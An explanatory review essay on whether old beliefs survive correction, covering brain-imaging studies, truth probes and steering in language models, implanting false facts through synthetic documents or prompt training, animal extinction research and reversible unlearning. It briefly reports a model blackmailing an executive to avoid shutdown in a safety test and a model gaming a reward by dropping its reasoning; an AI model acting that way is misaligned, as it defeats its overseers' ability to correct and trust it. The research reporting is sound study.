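A bulb needs a complete circuit to light, but many people think a single wire from a battery is enough. In *Differences in Brain Activation Between Novices and Experts in Science*, Masson, Potvin and colleagues (2014) scanned people while they judged pictures of simple circuits. When a picture showed a bulb lit with only one wire, experts had more activity than novices in regions associated with *inhibition*, the ability to suppress a thought or response. Foisy and colleagues (2015) reported a similar difference with the mistaken idea that heavier balls fall faster.

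The researchers argue that experts probably still have the misconception, because they would have nothing to suppress if learning physics had erased it. This would also explain why people in speeded tests hesitate over scientific statements that contradict intuition.

*Brain-based mechanisms underlying conceptual change in electricity*, an early conference abstract from the Université du Québec à Montréal, describes experts as people who have gone through the change in understanding and novices as people who have not. But experts also know more physics, have more practice with circuit diagrams and give the opposite answer to the one-wire picture. Any of these differences could affect brain activity. Even an expert who had never believed that one wire was enough would notice that the picture was wrong.

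*An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders* (Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory with people who had a more similar education. The participants were students of medicine and related subjects who had all learned how blood flows through a narrow section of a vessel. Blood speeds up there because the same amount has to pass through a smaller space. Many people expect it to slow down, like cars when a road narrows.

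The students judged 82 short films of a blood cell moving through a vessel. Some films showed the cell speeding up or slowing down at a narrowing. In others, the vessel had no narrowing, and the cell either kept a constant speed or changed speed for no reason. Twenty students correctly judged at least 90% of the films with a narrowing, and 27 got at least 90% of them wrong. The students who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

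If the students who understood blood flow had to suppress the misconception, their inhibition regions should have been more active. Versteeg and colleagues found no region that was more active in this group. The only difference was in the putamen, a region deep in the brain that they tentatively connected with memory, which was more active in the students who were wrong.

Among the students who understood, parts of the prefrontal cortex did respond more to films showing the misconception than to films of blood flowing normally through an even vessel. But parts of the prefrontal cortex also responded more when blood changed speed in an even vessel, which hardly anyone thinks is right. The activity may therefore come from noticing any kind of error. These students were slightly slower than the others on every type of film, but no slower on the misconception than on the rest, so their response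 times showed no sign of a conflict either.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With groups of 20 and 27, a single comparison at the usual significance threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.84 standard deviations, and a search of the whole brain requires a larger one. The films were also repetitive, so after a few of them a student could apply the rule that blood speeds up at a narrowing without thinking about cars.

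Versteeg and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies, including those by Masson and Foisy, found no significant difference in inhibition regions after correcting for the number of comparisons. This correction matters a great deal in brain imaging. If researchers test 50,000 cubes separately and accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false positive for each, they should expect about 50 false positives even if there is no real difference in any of them.

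### From a region to a belief

Better statistics would clarify which regions respond, but not what their activity means. Researchers have interpreted activity in the same regions in quite different ways.

| Region | When researchers found or expected a difference | What they took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Precuneus | Less activity on hearing a retraction (Gordon and colleagues, 2017) | The person is failing to integrate the retraction |
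| Precuneus | More activity when a retracted cause reappears (Gordon and colleagues, later experiments) | The person has stored both versions |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Expected on hearing a retraction, but not found (Gordon and colleagues, 2017) | The person has noticed a contradiction |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Expected in people who understand blood flow, but not found (Versteeg and colleagues) | The person is suppressing a misconception |

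Deuker, Müller and colleagues (2013) added another interpretation of anterior cingulate activity in *Playing nice*. They scanned people who were remembering things as part of a real group to find out whether those who conformed had accepted the others' answers or were only being agreeable. They expected the hippocampus to be involved in accepting information and the anterior cingulate in "playing nice". Activity in the anterior cingulate could therefore suggest that someone has spotted an error, is holding back an old belief or is trying to get along with the group.

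Working backwards from activity in a region to a mental process is called *reverse inference*. How much it can tell us depends on how often the region is active without that process. Let *A* be activity in a region and *S* the suppression of an old belief. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*S* | *A*) = *P*(*A* | *S*) *P*(*S*) / [*P*(*A* | *S*) *P*(*S*) + *P*(*A* | not *S*) *P*(not *S*)]

Suppose the probability of suppression is 50% before the scan, and the region is active in 80% of tasks that involve suppression. If the region is active in only 10% of other tasks, seeing activity raises the probability of suppression to 89%. If it is active in 60% of other tasks, the probability rises only to 57%. These percentages are invented, but regions such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate take part in so many tasks that the second case is probably closer to the truth. Gordon and colleagues call their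 ideas about what the precuneus and angular gyrus were doing "mere reverse inferences".

Even if researchers could be sure that an expert was suppressing something, they would not know what. It might be a belief that one wire is enough, or only an urge to press the "correct" button on seeing a lit bulb. Gendler would call an urge like that an alief. To show that an old belief remains, researchers would need evidence that it can still guide reasoning.

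A scan also only records activity, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition requires evidence that changing a representation changes what a person or model does. Brain injuries provide some evidence of cause and effect. *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (2012) reports that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex made people more likely to believe misleading advertisements. This suggests that the region helps people doubt what they read, but not that it stores their beliefs about particular products. *The neuroscience of social conformity* reports that the hormone oxytocin and the stimulant methylphenidate affect how much people go along with a group, but these drugs act on much more than one memory.

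A stronger test of whether physics experts keep their misconceptions would be to briefly disrupt the brain regions thought to suppress them, for example with magnetic stimulation. If experts then began to accept circuits with one wire, but still rejected faulty circuits that nobody finds plausible, that would be strong evidence that they still had the misconception.

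## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Unlike brain scans, recordings of a language model's activations are exact, but researchers don't know in advance what the numbers mean. To find out whether a model represents a statement as true, they usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. If a model has only learned to say that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe might show that it still represents the claim as false.

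### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. In Llama 3.3 70B, this gives a list of 8,192 numbers, *h*. The probe turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

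*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

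Suppose each list had only two numbers, and training produced *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1. A statement with activations (2, 1) would get 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* would be about 0.82. A statement with activations (0, 1) would get −1.5, so *p* would be about 0.18. We can picture *w* as a direction in space, with true statements further along it than false ones.

A probe with 8,192 weights can separate 200 statements almost perfectly even if their labels are random, so success on the training statements shows very little. Researchers therefore test the probe on new statements, preferably about another subject. If a probe trained on statements about the locations of cities also works on statements about what Spanish words mean, it has probably found something more general than geography.

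In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues found such a direction without labels by looking for one that gives opposite values to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements in *The Geometry of Truth* and found that the activations for true and false statements formed separate groups. Moving activations along the direction between the groups changed how the model judged statements.

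Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that a probe may track something that merely correlates with truth. For example, people repeat "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan", so a probe that detected familiar claims would do well on capital cities and fail on popular myths. This is a particular worry with implanted facts, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F has been exposed to the claim many times. A familiarity probe would classify it as true whether or not the model believed it.

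### Probing implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They checked that the probes also worked on other sets of simple statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. Each test question had one answer that matched the false fact and one that matched the truth. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

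By this measure, both prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked for most facts, though not for the most egregious ones. The probes therefore classified most prompted facts as true, even though models often abandon those facts when challenged. The probes may have detected familiarity, since a persuasive prompt also makes a claim familiar. Or they may have correctly detected what the model was treating as true at that moment, which a different prompt could change. Either way, a standard probe doesn't distinguish a belief stored in the weights from an assumption taken from the prompt.

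The researchers therefore designed a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of these 60 facts, they trained a probe on true and false statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. They call these probes adversarial because they are trained to find a direction that classifies implanted falsehoods as false and real truths as true.

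The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false. They missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no single direction separates these facts from genuine knowledge. That conclusion may be a little strong, because a probe trained on only 59 facts could fail to find a direction that exists. For events after the cutoff, there may also have been no old belief for the probes to detect.

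### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to belief. Someone might remember which facts they learned from a particular textbook, and a good enough brain scan might identify those facts, but the person could still believe all of them. Similarly, generated documents might leave traces in a model that mark a claim as coming from synthetic text without marking it as false.

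The 20 implanted true facts were meant to address this problem. They also came from synthetic documents, so a probe that labelled everything synthetic as false would have got them wrong. When Slocum and colleagues left them out of the training, the probes identified more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, which suggests that SDF leaves such traces. The probes still often labelled two of those facts as true, along with all the facts about later events.

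To find out what an adversarial probe was using, the researchers compared its direction with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, each active on only a few kinds of text. Some of the features that counted against a statement were unsurprising, such as one for conspiracy theories and one for false claims about geography and history. But another responded to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if a pitcher threw a baseball at 90% of the speed of light.

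The probe also favoured features for things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have been detecting the writing style of the model that produced them. If so, a model could fully believe the implanted fact and still fail the test. Slocum and colleagues say that a very capable model that knew about SDF might also notice such traces and start to doubt the claims that appear with them.

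Probes can also test whether implanting a fact changes how a model represents related claims. In small experiments with two Llama models, researchers implanted three false facts, including the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024. They then probed claims that the discovery would make more likely, such as that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. In the 3-billion-weight model, related claims scored as more likely after all three implants, but the scores for unrelated claims also changed. In the 8-billion-weight model, scores for unrelated claims changed less, but only one of the three facts clearly affected the scores for related claims.

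The probes also separated ordinary true and false statements less clearly after this training. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so training on an unusual kind of text may be enough to cause much of the drop. The weaker separation also makes shifts in the scores for related claims harder to interpret, because it moves high and low scores towards the middle even if the model's belief about any particular claim has not changed.

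### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They wanted it to treat the fact as its own knowledge rather than play along with its instructions, as an ordinary model does.

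The researchers had a language model write about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, from astronomy to video games, along with documents that treated each fact as true. Before each training document, they put its fact between the markers. The model under study, Qwen3-8B, learned to predict the document but not the fact. This could teach it the general rule that whatever is between the markers is true in the text that follows. The researchers also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the markers were missing, empty or irrelevant to the question.

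They then tested the model on false facts it had never trained on. A response counted towards the *belief rate* only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

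Part of this rise comes from the model no longer mentioning its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the false fact in 30% of responses, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8% of responses. It is sensible for a model to say "according to the facts provided", and if it stops saying so, it has not necessarily come to believe the fact. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, training raised the share of responses that followed the fact to about 0.9, but the share that did so without mentioning the prompt never rose above 0.2.

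On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained 8B model came close to models that had each learned a single fact through SDF. It did worse when the researchers pushed back. After two rebuttals, it kept asserting the false fact in 47% of conversations, which was less often than the SDF models but more often than the original model, which almost never did. Facts dated after the knowledge cutoff, which are the easiest to implant with SDF, were among the hardest here. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model knew nothing else about these events, so it attributed the information to the prompt.

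The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. The method had one advantage over ordinary SDF: it did less damage to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### Rewarding the measure of belief

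To stop the model from mentioning its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour researchers want. A judge model read each response, including the reasoning. It gave a reward of 1 if the model acted as though the fact was true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The added training raised the belief rate further and brought it level with SDF on some tests.

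But this training rewards almost exactly what the belief rate measures, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of belief. The model may only have learned not to say where the fact came from. In one early run with a different training setting, it scored a perfect 1.0 after it had almost stopped writing any reasoning.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for evidence in the model's activations, where the reward did not apply directly.

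### Looking for the word "false"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used their *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method translates activations from the middle of a model into words that those activations tend to make the model say, immediately or later.

A language model builds up its activations layer by layer, and its final step turns those of the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The middle layers encode information differently, so applying this final step to them directly often gives nonsense. To translate between the two, researchers measure how much each number in the last layer would change if they slightly changed each number in a middle layer. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian. It varies with the text, so they average it over many texts and over the current and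 later positions in each:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(middle layer)

Multiplying a middle-layer activation by *J* gives an approximate last-layer activation, which the model's final step can turn into a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to identify what an activation makes the model likely to say regardless of the current text. In one example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

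Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten highest-ranked tokens. They also included 35 Chinese terms, because Qwen models often use Chinese internally. The table shows the average count in layers 16 to 28, right after each model had read the fact and before it started to answer.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of "false"-related words |
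|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF, trained on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| SDF, trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False, and new to the model | 0.013 |

The original model's activations differed clearly between true and false facts, while those of the model trained to believe its prompt barely differed. The SDF result is a useful check because the count dropped to nearly zero for the fact the model had learned but not for other facts.

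The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning had changed the model's internal coordinates too much for a lens made for the original model to work. They made a new lens for each trained model and got much the same result. They also placed simple false statements in the prompt without the markers. For these statements, the count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, compared with almost zero between the markers. So the lens could still detect some falsehood after training, but the training had weakened the signal even outside the markers, where it was not supposed to have an effect.

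These results make it less likely that the model disbelieved the facts while responding as if they were true. However, the lens detects what a model is disposed to say, and all the training discouraged it from saying that the marked facts were false. The documents never contradicted them, and the reinforcement learning never rewarded responses that did. Training could therefore have removed words expressing disbelief from the lens's output while leaving other signs of disbelief that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens is incomplete and, in its basic form, covers only concepts that a single token can express.

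If the count measures doubt, the model should also be easier to argue out of facts with higher counts. Across 80 facts, this was true after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of −0.37 between the count and how often the model held its position. Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03, so the lens count did not predict which facts the model would keep defending. The counts were already close to zero at that stage, so they may have varied too little to predict anything.

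The researchers had hoped to use the method in safety tests, where a model may behave differently if it suspects that the situation is artificial. They gave a trained 27B model the role of an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs when a marked fact stated that the mailbox was real, and in 13 of 120 runs without the fact. This difference could be due to chance. Even without the fact, the model had rarely said that the scenario was a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed facts of this kind about its own situation.

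### Truth directions that depend on the framing

All these methods assume that a direction or a lens means the same thing wherever researchers apply it. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined how much a model's apparent beliefs depend on what else counts as true. They tested 16 open models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings.

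The researchers included statements about things that don't exist, alongside true and false statements. Some came from well-known fiction, such as that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names invented for research, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then trained a second probe with one kind of invented statement relabelled as true. They counted the genuinely true statements that the first probe classified as true and the second did not.

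In another version, a model read 100 of the invented statements in its prompt, presented as things to believe, and then judged whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The table shows the percentage of all true statements that were no longer judged true.

| Subject | Probe, unfamiliar names | Probe, known fiction | Answers, unfamiliar names | Answers, known fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
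| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medical treatments | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

Unfamiliar names had the larger effect every time. Models seem to represent known fiction separately, but they seem to represent a statement about Norminsk much like one about a real city they know little about. This may also help explain why implanted claims about recent events are so hard to tell from genuine knowledge.

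Relabelling moved the researchers' dividing line but left the models' activations unchanged, so the probe figures don't measure beliefs that the models gave up. They show how close the activations for true statements are to those for invented ones, and therefore how much a probe's classifications depend on the choice of training examples.

The answers changed more than the table suggests. In the city test, models initially called only about 61% of the true statements true, so a loss of 36 points means they stopped calling more than half of those statements true. But Dies and colleagues did not run a comparison using 100 ordinary statements, so some of the change may come from the long prompt itself.

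### Truth directions that flip during a conversation

The activations themselves can also change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They placed each possible answer after the question and read the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it processed "Yes" or "No". For a set of questions, they calculated

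margin = sum of [φ(*q*, correct answer) − φ(*q*, incorrect answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3, which means that the probe now favours the wrong answer.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative, even for basic science. Their probe had probably detected which answer the model should give, which is normally the true one. So they trained new probes on data that included opposite-day examples, and these distinguished true from false whether or not the model was reversing its answers. The model's stated answer changed, but its activations still contained a representation of the truth, which is what researchers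 hope a probe will detect.

The better probes still failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a script in which an assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers to questions about chakras above true ones, while its scores on general science changed little. The model's own answers shifted in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

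A published conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, although it is harder to say which answers are correct. A script written by another model was enough to produce the effect. When two models in the script argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. A science-fiction story on the same subject had much less effect. After the chakra conversation, one further exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies moved the representations part of the way back.

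Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its underlying knowledge had not changed. That fits the rapid switching and the fact that its weights never changed. If so, the probe was detecting what was true within the role. In the chakra conversation, a researcher using the probe as a lie detector would have found nothing wrong, because the model's activations also represented the false answers as true. The study covered only a few conversations. The change was weaker in a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and barely visible in a 4-billion-weight one, so larger models may be more prone to it.

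This suggests that it would be better to probe for implanted facts while arguing with the model. Slocum and colleagues argued with their models and probed them in separate tests, and combining the tests could connect the two results. If a model keeps answering 450°F while the probe's result moves back to 350°F, the model probably no longer represents 450°F as true.

### Changing activations as well as reading them

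A probe can find information that the model never uses. A thermometer on the outside of an oven, for instance, may track the heat inside very well, but warming the thermometer won't bake a cake. To test for Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, researchers have to change the activations. The simplest way, called *steering*, is to add a chosen direction *v* to the activations while the model is running:

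*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. If *v* represents truth and the model uses it, a push towards "true" should make the model accept statements it would otherwise reject, and reason from them.

Representations identified by the Jacobian lens have passed tests of this kind. Anthropic reports that once the representation of "France" is active in Claude, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers suppressed all the representations that the lens identifies, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but could no longer do more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake", and when researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before.

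Sutradhar and Roger only read the lens. They could also have removed the "false"-related representations from the original model and checked whether it then accepted the false claims in its prompt. If it did, those representations would help cause the model to reject falsehoods, and their absence from the trained model would be much stronger evidence that training changed its belief. If it still rejected the claims, the word count would be a poor guide to belief.

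Xu and colleagues used steering to find out what their reinforcement learning had changed. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations just before the answer, using puzzle cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong. Adding this average difference to the original model's activations, without changing its weights, made it better at new cases. In the puzzle about number rules, it reduced failures to update after a correction by 92.3% and failures to keep a supported answer by 78.6%. In the circuit puzzle, the reductions were only 23.5% and 20.7%.

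So the direction affects how the model handles evidence, but it may not represent a belief. The push could make the model check the list of possibilities more carefully, which would improve its answers whatever it believed. To show that a direction represents a particular belief, researchers would need to find that it changes only the answers that depend on that belief.

An intervention that works in one setting may not work in another. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to isolated questions about chakras. After the long conversation about chakras, the same direction made it more likely to answer "no". The direction worked as expected throughout the conversation about consciousness, so testing only that conversation would not have revealed the reversal.

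## Whether the old belief returns after new learning

Probes and steering examine what a model represents at one moment. Researchers can also teach a model or a person something new and see whether an old belief comes back. Suppose someone can no longer recall any of a friend's phone number. If they relearn it after one reading and most people need five, some memory of it had probably survived. Recalling the whole number after reading only the first four digits would be stronger evidence. Those digits can't have taught them the others, so the others must still have been in memory.

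### What comes back after extinction

Psychologists have mostly used this kind of test on simple conditioning. In many experiments, a rat learns to fear a tone that comes before an electric shock. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the rat stops reacting, a stage called *extinction*.

An influential theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, treats extinction as unlearning. If *V* is the strength of the link between the tone and the shock, each trial changes it by

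Δ*V* = α(λ − *V*)

where λ is 1 if the shock follows the tone and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.5, the link grows to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three trials. Without the shock, it then halves on every trial until almost nothing is left. By then the rat is in the same state as one that never learned the link, so it should take just as long to learn it again.

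Researchers now widely accept that extinction does not erase the original link, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviewed four ways the old response returns.

| Effect | What happens after extinction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes | The tone causes fear again |
| Renewal | The animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place | The tone causes fear again, most strongly in the place where the animal first learned to fear it |
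| Reinstatement | The animal receives a few shocks without the tone | The tone causes fear again, mainly in the place where those shocks happened |
| Reacquisition | The tone and the shock occur together again | Fear often returns faster than an animal would learn it from scratch |

Only reacquisition gives the animal new evidence that the tone predicts a shock. In reinstatement, the extra shocks give it a reason to fear the chamber, and that fear might spread to any sound it hears there. But Bouton found that fear of a chamber increased fear of a tone much less if the tone had never gone through extinction.

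The returning response can be strong. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then spent 20 sessions in which the lever delivered nothing. Some rats had these sessions in a different chamber. When they returned to the original chamber, they pressed the lever about as often as they had at the start of the 20 sessions, although it still delivered no drug.

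People show similar effects. Students who were afraid of spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress the session had removed came back when they saw the spider again in the other place, compared with about 7.5% in the same place. In another study, social drinkers repeatedly saw and smelled beer without drinking it, which reduced their urge to drink. In a different room, 69% to 92% of the lost responses returned.

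Bouton compares a tone after extinction to an ambiguous word. Just as "Fire!" means different things in a cinema and at a shooting range, the tone means "shock" or "no shock" depending on the context, which includes time as well as place. Animals tend to treat the second thing they learn about a signal as an exception that applies only where they learned it. This would explain why fear returns even in a third place that the animal links with neither conditioning nor extinction, and why a cue from the extinction sessions reduces the return of fear, much as Chae and colleagues' reminders helped people retain a fact-check.

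Although fast relearning is good evidence that an old memory survived, slow relearning doesn't reliably show that the memory is gone. After many extinction trials, animals sometimes relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the original memory has survived. Bouton attributes this to the setting, which he says keeps reminding the animals of extinction.

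Extinction may still weaken the original memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that responses usually recover only in part, and that extinction changes the connections between neurons in ways that look like a weakening of the old link. The overwriting and competition explanations could therefore both be partly right.

### Rewriting a memory after a reminder

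Even if extinction leaves the old memory in place, something else might change it. In 2000, Karim Nader and colleagues reported that rats lost a learned fear of a tone if they heard the tone again and then received a drug that blocks protein production in the amygdala. The drug did not have this effect without the reminder. The researchers concluded that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process called *reconsolidation*.

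Schiller and colleagues (2010) tried to use this period in people without giving them a drug. Participants learned to expect a shock to the wrist when they saw certain images, and the researchers measured their fear by how much they sweated. The next day, everyone went through extinction. One group saw a reminder ten minutes beforehand, another six hours beforehand, and a third saw none. A day later, fear had returned in every group except the one with the ten-minute reminder.

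This suggested that a well-timed reminder could make therapy for phobias permanent, but the result has been hard to repeat. Kindt and Soeter tried twice with pictures of spiders, which are closer to what people with phobias fear than Schiller and colleagues' coloured squares, and fear returned both times, according to *Are fear memories erasable?*. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered 242 studies in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* and found that only a minority of later experiments had reproduced the reminder effect. One experiment that failed to reproduce it had 244 participants.

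Experiments with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, have had mixed results too. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* lists several in which the drug eliminated a learned fear response after a reminder, and several that did not find this effect. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce a result from their own laboratory, though they say their data are not straightforward to interpret. Supporters of the theory often reply that a reminder works only under certain conditions, such as when it contains a surprise. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* concludes that the known conditions are not enough to explain the failures.

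A memory may survive even when an experiment seems to have erased it. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*, cite animal studies with stronger drugs in which a fear that seemed lost came back when the animals received the drug again before the test. The animals had apparently kept the memory but could retrieve it only in the drugged state in which they had last stored it.

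Some animal results, however, suggest that an old memory can be lastingly weakened or erased. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice with a month-old fear explored an unfamiliar space for five minutes, then had a reminder and extinction two hours later. Their fear did not return with time, in a new place or after further shocks, although the first of these experiments had only nine or ten mice per group. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that ordinary extinction leaves the memory intact, but that presenting the outcome without the signal erases it. This seems to conflict with reinstatement, in which shocks without the tone bring fear back. But Bouton also describes rats that received only shocks, in a second chamber, and later feared the tone less than untreated rats did. He reports a suggestion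 that they had got used to the shocks, which would make the tone less frightening even if they still expected a shock to follow.

### Conditioned fear and belief

A conditioned expectation differs from a belief in a proposition. The students in the tarantula experiment rated their distress, not whether they thought the spider could hurt them. Some may have been sure all along that it was harmless, just as Gendler's visitors believe the glass walkway is safe but still shrink back from the edge.

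A few measures come closer to belief. Many human studies ask participants how strongly they expect a shock, and in Kindt and Soeter's experiments this expectation also returned. Bouton mentions that researchers have found renewal in people's judgements about whether one thing causes another. But these judgements concern a pairing that participants learned in a laboratory and have no other reason to accept. Someone who believes that the mercury in vaccines is harmful may have reasons for the belief, and can read an argument that removes them. Extinction only shows participants that the shock no longer comes, and gives them no reason to doubt that it came before.

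The conditioning research therefore makes it more plausible that an old belief competes with a correction, but evidence that people forget corrections must come from studies of corrections.

### Bringing back facts that a model unlearned

*Unlearning* is training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a language model. A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it.

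Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different from those it would have had if the right answer had been 1949. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning and the answer should share no information:

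*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and *Y* for the correct answer.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used something like the phone number test. They took a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Retraining could undo a general habit of withholding facts of that kind, but it could not teach the model the 157 facts it left out.

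To measure the result, they calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The tests were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right and the rate wouldn't fall to zero even if no knowledge returned. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, that is about 83% of the original knowledge.

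Two checks support the method. In the first, the researchers retrained Llama 3 8B on some of a set of randomly invented birthdays it had never seen. Its score on the rest rose to 31% at most, not far above chance. In the second, they deliberately hid the birthdays by storing them using only the first half of the model's layers, then running unlearning on only the second half, so the information had to still be there. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining.

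The results were different when the model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one such set of facts, but if they are right, a claim implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) might be easier to remove than the older fact it was meant to replace.

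Like slow relearning in animals, a low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone. A model might suppress each fact in a different way, in which case retraining it on some facts would not recover the others.

### Unlearning in 2025 and 2026

Later work has largely confirmed the problem. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six methods and found that they tended to fail in one of two ways. After some, emphasising the relevant keywords in the prompt was enough to recover much of the "forgotten" knowledge. Others disrupted the model so broadly that it lost knowledge it was supposed to keep. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the conclusion that unlearning is about as easy to reverse as ordinary safety training, because both mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

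One possible reason, according to the survey, is that a standard unlearning method can leave the weights at a point where the model suppresses the knowledge but almost any small change, such as retraining on a few examples, makes it available again. Some researchers therefore simulate an attacker's changes during unlearning and train the model to withstand them.

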